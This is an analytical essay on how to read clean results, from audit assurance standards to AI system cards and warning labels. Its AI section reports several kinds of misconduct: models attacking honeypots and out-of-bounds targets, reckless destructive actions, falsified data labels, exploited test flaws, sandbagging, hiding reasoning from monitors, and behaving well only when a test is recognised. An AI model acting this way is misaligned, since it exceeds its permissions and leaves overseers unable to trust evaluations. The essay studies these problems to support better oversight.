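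The summary of work is supposed to show readers such differences, but it is often hard to interpret. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, quotes the assurance statement on Coca-Cola's greenhouse gas emissions for 2022. The reviewers wrote that they had mainly applied analytical procedures, questioned the people responsible and learned how the company managed its data. Readers can learn from this what kinds of work the reviewers did, but not how large an error they would have noticed.

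The standard doesn't require auditors to give a sensitivity figure, because it assumes they usually cannot quantify the level of assurance. In the working paper *Can Customized Procedure Descriptions Communicate Information Credibility?* (2018), the accounting researchers Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney question the standard's reliance on summaries of procedures. They ask how ordinary readers could work out the level of assurance from a list of procedures if professionals can't quantify it, and they point out that the IAASB cited no research showing that readers could. Auditors could at least measure parts of their work by seeding a copy of the company's logs with errors. That would not give a figure for the whole engagement, but it would be more informative than a list of procedures alone.

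### The dispute over the negative form

Accountants traditionally called a reasonable assurance conclusion the "positive form" and a limited assurance conclusion the "negative form". When the IAASB began revising ISAE 3000, it heard that these labels were confusing and made limited assurance sound less valuable than it was. Its 2011 draft dropped them from the definitions. The final standard still calls for a "positive form" in reasonable assurance, but describes the limited assurance conclusion without the word "negative". Accountants still use the old label, including on ICAEW's website and in FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?*, a guide from the Canadian standard-setters.

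The board also considered replacing "nothing has come to our attention" with more affirmative wording, such as that the information "is credible", "appears credible" or "is plausible". It decided that readers could misunderstand the basis for such a conclusion, and the accounting firm KPMG (2011) agreed in its comments on the draft. This seems right, because "the 96 percent figure is credible" describes the figure, and a reader could easily forget that the conclusion came from a light check.

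But the board had also heard the opposite complaint, that some readers thought "nothing has come to our attention" gave as much assurance as an auditor's opinion, or even more. The mistake is understandable, because "nothing" sounds absolute, while "in our opinion" sounds like a hedge to anyone who doesn't know how much work an audit opinion requires.

As a remedy, the board kept the sentence and added a warning. A limited assurance report must now state that the auditor did less work than reasonable assurance would have required, and that the assurance is therefore "substantially lower".

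### Whether readers notice the difference

In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) tested warnings of this kind. They gave each participant either a limited or a reasonable assurance report, with or without a statement contrasting the two levels, and measured how much the participant knew about assurance. Without the statement, readers could not tell the levels apart. When only the limited report included it, as was already usual, only the better-informed readers could tell them apart. When both reports included it, less informed readers could too.

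The final version of ISAE 3000, which appeared after this experiment, requires the contrast only in limited assurance reports. Adding a sentence to reasonable assurance reports would take almost no effort, and it would help the readers who most need it, because people who see only those reports have no other way of learning that a weaker kind exists.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. Hodge et al. found that, overall, the level of assurance did not significantly affect how reliable readers considered a sustainability report. Readers had more confidence in reasonable assurance from a top accounting firm than from a specialist consultant, but for limited assurance the provider made no difference. Sheldon tested reports in which some figures had limited assurance and others reasonable assurance, which the standard allows. Nonprofessional investors generally found these reports as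 credible as those with a single level of assurance.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025), which examines the "expectation gap", the difference between what readers expect from auditors' work and what auditors think it provides. Researchers have studied this gap in ordinary financial audits since the 1970s, but Bhaskar and colleagues say they are the first to look for it in limited assurance.

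The participants were 117 MBA students, who stood in for nonprofessional investors, and 110 auditors with an average of 8.7 years' experience. Everyone read the same statement by a fictional electronics manufacturer about cutting its water use, and either a limited or a reasonable assurance report on it. They then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

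| Average confidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The students noticed the difference, but they adjusted their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups were about equally confident with reasonable assurance, but the students were significantly more confident than the auditors with limited assurance.

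The students had more help than most real readers get, so an investor skimming a 100-page sustainability report would probably do worse. The limited assurance report warned that the auditor's work was "substantially less in scope" and did not provide an opinion. The students also had to answer questions about what they had read, and those who got an answer wrong received feedback and had to try again.

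The evidence that the gap is larger for limited assurance is modest. Bhaskar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.042 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the direction they had predicted. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Nobody knows how often statements like this one are wrong after a clean limited assurance report, so the auditors could be too confident as well, or not confident enough.

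### Sustainability reports

This matters most for sustainability reports, where limited assurance has become the norm. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a survey which found that 66 percent of the S&P 500 companies that published such reports for 2023 paid for assurance on at least part of them. In the larger Russell 1000 index, fewer than 10 percent of the companies that reported chose reasonable assurance.

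The IAASB has written a separate standard for these reports, ISSA 5000. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to Greensutra's *Limited vs reasonable assurance for sustainability reports?*. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Supplemental Guidance* (2025) provides model reports for both levels. For limited assurance, it shows only where the summary of work might go, how it might be structured and what it might generally cover. A fixed text would not suit such varied engagements well, but auditors get the least help with the part of the report that readers most need.

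The European Union had planned to move towards reasonable assurance. Under the earlier law, the European Commission could adopt standards for it by October 2028, after assessing whether auditors and companies could cope. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), now in force, drops that plan to avoid raising companies' costs. The Commission must instead adopt standards for limited assurance by 1 July 2027, nine months later than originally planned. The standards must set out the procedures auditors perform and the types of conclusion they may give. If the Commission makes the procedures specific enough, limited assurance reports from European companies could become easier to compare than reports under ISAE 3000 are now.

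Some other governments still intend to require reasonable assurance. Australia's standard-setter describes a timetable that phases in both limited and reasonable assurance for climate reports (AUASB, 2025). Bhaskar and colleagues report that California plans to require limited assurance on certain greenhouse gas emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. They found no expectation gap with reasonable assurance, which gives some support to such plans, but they did not study whether closing the gap would be worth the cost. European companies can still pay for reasonable assurance voluntarily, though the American figures suggest that few will.

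## What AI developers conclude from clean evaluations

AI developers have no equivalent of the auditors' fixed wordings. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports the tests they ran on it, and they choose how to phrase each result. Three claims appear often: "we saw no such behaviour", "the model cannot do this" and "we cannot rule this out". These claims need very different evidence, even though they sound similar.

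### "We saw no such behaviour"

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a good example of the most modest claim. Earlier OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while attempting difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI then gave Astra the hardest exercises from the same collection and planted a honeypot, a second copy of the answer in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4 percent of the time at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra "did not make any attacks at the honeypot".

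Sol serves as a positive control. A model that attacked as often as Sol would complete ten runs without an attack only about once in 3,000 tries, so Astra's clean result is strong evidence that it doesn't behave like Sol in this setting. OpenAI claims no more than that, and warns that the result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", because the test involved only two planted services and unusually hard exercises.

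Results from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, justified the warning. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules explicitly forbade internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. OpenAI printed these results in the same card as the honeypot result, so readers can see how much a model's results depend on the test.

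OpenAI also had Astra redo 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation. An automated monitor found no action that belonged to a broader misaligned plan, its most serious category. The monitor has raised this flag on artificial cases that OpenAI made to check it, but all its other flags in this category were mistakes, so OpenAI has never seen it catch a real plan. The monitor also relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there.

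Anthropic made a looser claim of this kind in its 2026 release announcement for Claude Mythos 5, saying that the level of misaligned behaviour in its automated assessment "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. In the system card, Anthropic added that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that it often recognises tests but doesn't always say so. The announcement refers readers to the card, but those who read only the claim about low misalignment will miss the main reasons for caution.

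### "The model cannot do this"

In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI writes that it has "not seen evidence" of steganographic reasoning, which is reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text. Later in the card, it writes that its "current evaluations indicate Astra is not able to perform" such reasoning. This second statement goes beyond what the testers saw to what the model can do, and it would be false if somebody with better prompts or more patience got Astra to reason this way.

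Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do. It includes the instructions they write, the tools they provide, the number of attempts they allow and the computing power they use. If they elicit poorly, the model scores below its real ability. A score is therefore normally a lower limit on what the model can do, while the claim that a model cannot do something requires an upper limit.

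A model is dangerous if testers measure a score above the threshold at which the ability becomes dangerous. If they measure a score below it, the best score anyone could get from the model could still be above it. To claim that the model cannot reach the threshold, testers need to estimate how many points their elicitation might have missed, add them to the measured score, and show that the total is still below the threshold.

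Evaluations can greatly understate what a model can do. Zach Stein-Perlman collected examples in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025). When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving the model credit for several attempts instead of one. If the danger threshold had been 0.5, the scoring method would have determined whether the model fell below it. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples, so they don't show how large the gap usually is. He also notes that Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, although Meta's argument for thinking so was wrong.

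More recent tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI hacking test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance under a particular setup and budget, and to call it a lower limit. By that advice, the Astra card should have said something like "did not, with this setup and this much effort" instead of "is not able to".

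Scores can also be too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, at first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After its reviewers threw out successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. This kind of error makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it doesn't help developers claim that a model cannot do something.

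A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this, Astra did so undetected. OpenAI stresses that this happened under instruction, and it does not report that Astra sandbagged without being told to in the test for hidden reasoning. But failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model is known to be able to fail on purpose.

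### "We cannot rule this out"

On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". Critical is the level above High in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model can reach Critical either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

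OpenAI tightened security around Astra before it had proof that the model had reached the Critical level. It also paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements and extended its monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent, including in training and testing. When it released Astra on 3 September, it reported that the model had reached that level.

Requiring safeguards whenever a developer "cannot rule out" that a model is dangerous reverses the usual burden of proof. A developer that adds safeguards only after someone shows danger benefits from weak tests, because they find nothing and it can carry on. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, weak tests rule out too little for the developer to avoid adding safeguards, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests.

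In the earlier example, the assistant still had an 8.6 percent chance of harm after a clean result from the check with 20 percent sensitivity. A developer who holds back a release only when there is evidence of danger could release it, but one who had to get the chance below 1 percent would need safeguards or a better check.

The weakness of reversing the burden of proof is that someone has to decide what counts as ruling out a danger. No test can exclude a danger completely, so whether a developer says it has ruled one out could depend on how cautious the developer is. In 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but reported that the smaller Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for biological weapons and did not need the stronger safeguards. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never explained how it had decided this. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet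 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. Unless a developer says in advance which results would rule the danger out, it can shift the burden of proof back whenever that suits it.

### Results without reasons

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized developers for publishing scores and conclusions without explaining how the scores supported the conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. On one, o3 did so well that the test was nearly too easy to be useful, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It may have had good reasons, but it didn't give them or say what score would have changed its conclusion.

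He found similar gaps elsewhere. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could help with such weapons, but no human scores for comparison. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises, though one model had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what would have been sufficient. He was less critical of DeepMind's hacking tests, where the scores were low enough to suggest the model was safe, even though DeepMind hadn't published its thresholds.

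Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, after consulting 23 experts. Under STREAM, a developer says which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, shows a sample question, describes how it elicited the model's abilities, and gives the number of runs and the uncertainty. It also says what evidence would have changed its conclusion. If some details could help an attacker, the developer can give them to an independent third party, who vouches for them publicly. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that STREAM assesses the quality of the report, not of the test. A developer could score well by thoroughly describing a poor test, though readers could at least see that it was poor.

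In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports against the standard's 23 criteria. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one report for some test, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what would have proved the conclusion wrong. For any single test, the Gemini report met, at least partly, no more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria, and the Claude report no more than 11 of 23.

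Two examples from Reed and colleagues show that the missing details matter. When they added human expert scores to DeepMind's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. One comparison unfairly favored the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. In OpenAI's version of a virology test, where the model had to pick one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. When the test's creators required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Readers of the o3 report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

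All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could have scored some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. Their sample was small and came from a single spring. Their overall impression was that reports were becoming more detailed.

The alignment section of the Astra card, which covers the model's behaviour rather than its knowledge of weapons, supports that impression. OpenAI identifies tests that it built after finishing Astra's training, so the model could not have learned to pass those particular tests. Half of the jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) in its fixed set came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that the absence of observed failures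 does not establish reliability across settings. These are real improvements, but they don't show whether developers now meet the criteria for biological tests that all three reports failed to meet in 2025.

### How developers defend their conclusions

Developers reply that they don't rely on any single clean result. OpenAI says in the Astra card that it weighs its alignment tests together with simulations of real use, the failures it still finds, and the limits of its monitoring.

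In 2025, researchers who had helped write Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 responded to a critic who had asked whether a deceptive model would have produced exactly the same report. They said they had never meant the assessment to prove the model safe. They also said they had learned a great deal from small, improvised tests that did not fit in the system card, and from testing earlier versions of the model during training. One of them argued that a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up at some stage of its development, though he did not think their methods were fully robust.

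The argument about earlier versions is good, because a model that hides its intentions well probably passed through a stage when it hid them badly, so tests along the way are more likely to catch it than a test at the end. But outsiders can't judge evidence they haven't seen. One of the researchers suggested offhand that neutral experts could read the internal record and say whether they agreed with the conclusions. That would be closer to an audit than anything in the 2025 reports.

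OpenAI's May 2026 guidance addresses much of the criticism about elicitation. It recommends that outside evaluators state which claim a test is meant to support, which version and safeguards they tested, what tools and budget the model had, and how they looked for problems such as refusals, broken tasks and leaked answers. "Capability claims are only as strong as the elicitation behind them," OpenAI writes. The advice would be just as useful in developers' own reports. But a footnote leaves open how evaluators should test claims about misalignment, and most claims of the form "we saw no such behaviour" are of this kind.

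### When a model recognises the test

Safety claims based on clean evaluations are harder to support partly because a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test and badly otherwise. If it detects every test, it will pass them all, as a safe model would. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a clean result provides no evidence about which kind of model it is.

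Recognising only some of the tests can also make an unsafe model much more likely to pass. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks that it thinks are real. If it never recognises a test, its chance of passing 100 of them is about 1 in 38,000. If it recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 1 percent overall, and its chance of passing all 100 rises to about 37 percent. Even that calculation is optimistic because it treats the tests as independent, and tests that the same team built in the same way will often share the same giveaway.

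Models can already recognise many tests when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score was how often it rated the test record as more test-like than the real one, across random pairs of the two. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the models scored between 76 and 89 percent. In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

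Li and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers usually measure whether models can tell tests from real use. All the models they compared tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use, so a model's score depended partly on which models' conversations were in the collection. They corrected for this as far as they could. Their results still show only what models can do when asked, and a model in the middle of a task might never consider whether it is being tested.

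Evaluators can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this catches only the cases in which the model mentions it. Li and colleagues report that models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time, though their behaviour does not clearly suggest that they are unaware of it. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 does not always say when it recognises a test. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that stated recognition was "significantly higher than in prior models", which could mean that the model recognises more tests or that it is more likely to mention the ones it recognises.

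It also matters whether recognizing a test changes what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats recognition and its effect on behaviour as separate questions, and warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers say what kind of recognition they measured. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that tested the effect directly. In one, researchers added thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. In another, the size and direction of the effect varied between models.

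Evidence from ordinary tests is harder to interpret. *SayDo* (2026) tested models controlling simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent when it didn't. The other two open models showed the same pattern. Suspicion may not be the cause of the difference, because an obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model worked out that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it still carried out the unsafe instruction.

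### Evaluators who withheld a conclusion

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to examine Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo also found references to being tested in Astra's reasoning in 50.6 percent of samples at the highest reasoning setting and 41.1 percent at the second-highest, where the figure for GPT-5.5 was 27.7 percent. Because of these references and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

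The count of 17 in 10,000 is accurate, but Apollo declined to draw a conclusion about the model from it, much as an auditor does in a disclaimer of opinion. That seems right. The drop from Sol's rate shows that something changed between the two models, but Astra could be more honest or better at spotting tests.

OpenAI tried to separate these explanations in its own simulation of coding tasks. Across all tasks, Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent. So the tasks where Astra mentioned being tested don't explain the improvement, although this result can't rule out unstated suspicion. OpenAI also tested the simulation's realism by having another model pick the real record from a pair. It picked the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected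 if the two were indistinguishable.

Test recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. In UK AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and it sometimes spotted actual inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had correctly worked out that they were not real, the attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do in a real network. UK AISI acknowledged this and began further experiments to investigate. It also pointed out that models from other developers had wrongly described parts of real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a model that attacks only what it believes is simulated could still attack real systems.

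Evaluators can sometimes report a clean result together with the doubt about it. To test whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, Apollo told it that high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 percent of these samples its reasoning showed signs that it recognised an alignment test. There were no such signs in the comparison samples without the threat. OpenAI included both findings in its guidance and argued that the signs of recognition give readers more information, even though they make the correct answers harder to interpret.

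### DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme

The most ambitious "cannot" claim comes from a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Proving that a model has no such goals is extremely hard, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe damage even if it had them.

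DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One was stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight would stop anyone less skilled. The other was basic situational awareness, the ability to know, seek out and use facts about itself and its surroundings. The model DeepMind tested did poorly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind concluded that this model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming.

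In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which found that nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests measured essentially the same ability. In each of the nine, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved a broken tool and information in log files, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Nine failures for the same reason are not much stronger evidence than one, as with requests written from one template.

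A model could also fail these tests for reasons unrelated to situational awareness, such as giving up too early or using its tools badly. Each test ran in a single session, so it could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions. The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion.

Their most serious objection is that the argument is circular. DeepMind took the failures as evidence that Gemini lacked situational awareness. But an aware model might recognise the tests and fail them on purpose. To treat the failures as genuine, DeepMind had to assume the model was not aware enough to do that, which is close to what it was trying to prove. DeepMind gave no separate evidence that an aware model would have passed.

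The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the measured behaviours, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked situational awareness in actual use. They chose not to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

Some of the reviewers' other objections are less convincing. They cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update disabled millions of computers, to show that severe harm doesn't require stealth. This is a fair criticism of the safety case's headline claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". It is a weaker criticism of the argument in the text, which was about deliberate scheming, because CrowdStrike's engineers weren't trying to do damage or avoid suspicion afterwards. The reviewers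 also apply the standards of industries such as aviation, though they admit they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research.

DeepMind had anticipated much of the criticism. It had acknowledged that its tests might be too narrow, that poor elicitation, sandbagging or test recognition could explain the failures, and that its human comparison scores were few and noisy. It still expected the conclusion to hold for the near future, meaning immediate successors within about four months. The reviewers replied that DeepMind had not estimated these risks or explained why they were acceptable. They also said that the gaps reflected the state of the field, and praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, which allowed outsiders to check them.

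The circularity is less damaging if abilities develop gradually, because some earlier model should then have been able to pass the tests but not yet inclined or able to hide it. If DeepMind saw no such model, that would be some evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures were genuine. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested for the ability to tell tests from real use. Its score tied for the lowest but was still 76 percent. Telling the two apart when asked is much easier than exploiting the difference unprompted, but it is a kind of situational awareness that DeepMind's eleven tests did not measure.

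One way to avoid this circular reasoning is to train the model to do as well as possible on very similar tasks before testing it. If it still fails, it is more likely to be unable than unwilling. One of the Anthropic researchers who defended the Opus 4 assessment expected such evidence to settle near-term worries about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The reviewers found no such step in DeepMind's safety case.

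## How people read a missing warning or a reassuring sign

A careful reader can weigh the claims in a system card or an audit report. Most people see only a warning on some posts and nothing on the rest, or a small icon beside a web address, and have to guess what somebody checked.

It is often reasonable to take a missing warning as good news. If a platform checks some headlines and flags the false ones, the headlines left without a flag are more likely to be true than a headline picked at random. A missing flag is a clean result, so the usual formula applies. Let c be the share of headlines that fact-checkers look at, and s their sensitivity on those headlines. If they never flag a true headline, a missing flag multiplies the odds that a headline is false by:

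1 − c × s

Suppose half of all headlines are false and the checkers catch 90 percent of the false ones they look at. If they check one headline in ten, 91 percent of false headlines go unflagged, and the probability that an unflagged headline is false drops from 50 percent to about 48 percent. A reader who thinks the checkers look at eight in ten would assume that only 28 percent of false headlines go unflagged, and would put that probability at about 22 percent. The reader's reasoning is correct, but the assumed checking rate is wrong. This mistake is easy to make because an unflagged headline looks the same whether or not anybody checked it.

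### The implied truth effect

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect* and tested it in two experiments. Their formal model is a fuller version of the calculation above. A reader starts with estimates of how likely a headline is to be true, how likely fact-checkers are to have looked at it, and how often they make mistakes. As long as the reader thinks checkers flag false headlines more often than true ones, Bayes' rule implies that a warning should lower the reader's belief in the headline and a missing warning should raise it.

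In the first experiment, 5,271 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, rated the accuracy of 24 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no tags. For the others, six of the 12 false headlines carried a tag that Facebook had introduced, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These shifts are small, and the rise for untagged headlines was about a third as large as the drop for tagged ones.

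The second experiment used a much more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. Participants were 1,568 social media users willing to share political content, who chose which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines. A third saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines.

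| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp, an unstamped headline might be unchecked, or it might have been checked and found true. Once a "TRUE" stamp was added, an unstamped headline could only be unchecked. If checkers are equally likely to look at true and false headlines, being unchecked is no evidence either way, so the model predicts that the effect will vanish, and it did. The participants' own accounts fit this explanation. Of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3 percent thought that the unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, compared with 16.0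 percent of those who saw both stamps.

The effect slightly reversed, which the model does not predict. People were less willing to share unstamped headlines than they would have been with no stamps on any headlines, perhaps because they worried about how sharing something unverified would look. This also made them less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

The participants in the "FALSE" group had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more. Of the 20 they saw, 16 were true, or 80 percent, compared with half of the headlines shown to the group without stamps. The experimenters had also told them that 75 percent of the headlines had been checked. The harm was that they extended the same trust to the four unstamped headlines that were false.

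Fact-checkers on a real platform reach only a small fraction of what people post, so most of that extra trust would be undeserved. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if a platform tags fewer than a third of its false headlines, the warnings will increase belief in false news overall. The second experiment's results for false headlines give about that figure, while the first experiment puts the break-even point nearer a quarter. Both figures could change, because the effect should shrink if readers realise how few headlines anyone has checked. Delay makes the problem worse. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and the story circulated untagged in the meantime.

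Not every experiment has detected the effect. In one with about 2,500 people, "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags on some false headlines made no statistically significant difference to belief in the untagged ones. The estimated increases were 0.02 and 0.04 points on a four-point scale, close to the 0.03 points in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, but the margins of error were several times larger. A study of this size could easily miss such a small effect, so its null result is little evidence against the effect.

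### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels for AI-generated images create a further problem because they describe how an image was made, while readers usually want to know whether the claim beside it is true. A genuine photograph of an old war, which correctly has no AI label, can be used to illustrate a false claim about a new war.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested how readers respond to such labels. They showed 24 simulated social media posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Half the posts made true claims and half had AI-generated images, with every combination included. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct "AI-Generated" label on every AI image, and the last saw posts in which a third of the images were mislabelled.

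Participants rejected false claims illustrated with AI images slightly more often when the images were labeled (84.9 percent of the time) than when they were not (82.1 percent). But the groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than the group that saw no labels (p = 0.046).

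These people had no good reason to trust the unlabelled posts more, unlike the participants who saw "FALSE" stamps. Exactly half of the unlabelled claims and half of the labelled ones were true, so the label was no guide to whether a claim was true. The experimenters had told participants only that the platform labels images that might be AI-generated, but many seem to have treated the label as a fact-check.

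One result does not fit this explanation well. If people took a missing label as a sign of truth, they should also have believed more of the true claims with human-made images, but the researchers found no difference there. They suggest that the labels may instead have drawn attention to the dangers of AI images and away from ordinary photographs used misleadingly. They also note that Altay and Gilardi, who put AI labels on text headlines, found no spillover to unlabelled ones. The effect on human-made images therefore needs to be replicated, preferably on a real platform, where people don't judge 24 posts in a row.

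*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports a related effect in a larger sample, with 11,044 people evaluating political news posts across two experiments. When only some of the AI images had labels, people thought the unlabelled content was more authentic. Overestimating authenticity is a milder error than believing a false claim, and some increase in perceived authenticity is justified if the labels catch some of the AI images. As in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels also lowered belief in posts whose claims were true.

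Other readers are suspicious even without a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a press agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many participants believed the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who did rated the news outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower. Labels did little to correct mistaken beliefs about an image's origin. People who barely notice labels can't infer much from a missing one, so the implied truth effect may apply less to images.

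The more AI images platforms label, the more a missing label should reassure a reader. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch et al. The auditors uploaded AI content that carried standard technical markers of its origin, and the platforms labelled only 61 percent of it. Platforms had labelled 33 percent of the deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk contexts. Suppose that one in five images about a conflict is a deepfake. If platforms label a third of the deepfakes and never label a real photograph, a missing label lowers the probability that an image is a deepfake from 20 percent to about 14 percent. A reader who assumes that platforms label 95 percent of deepfakes would put that probability at about 1 percent.

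The people who post images also influence which ones go unlabelled, since platforms often rely on them to disclose their use of AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points to studies in which labelled content got less engagement, which gives people a reason not to disclose. People who use AI images to deceive have an even stronger reason.

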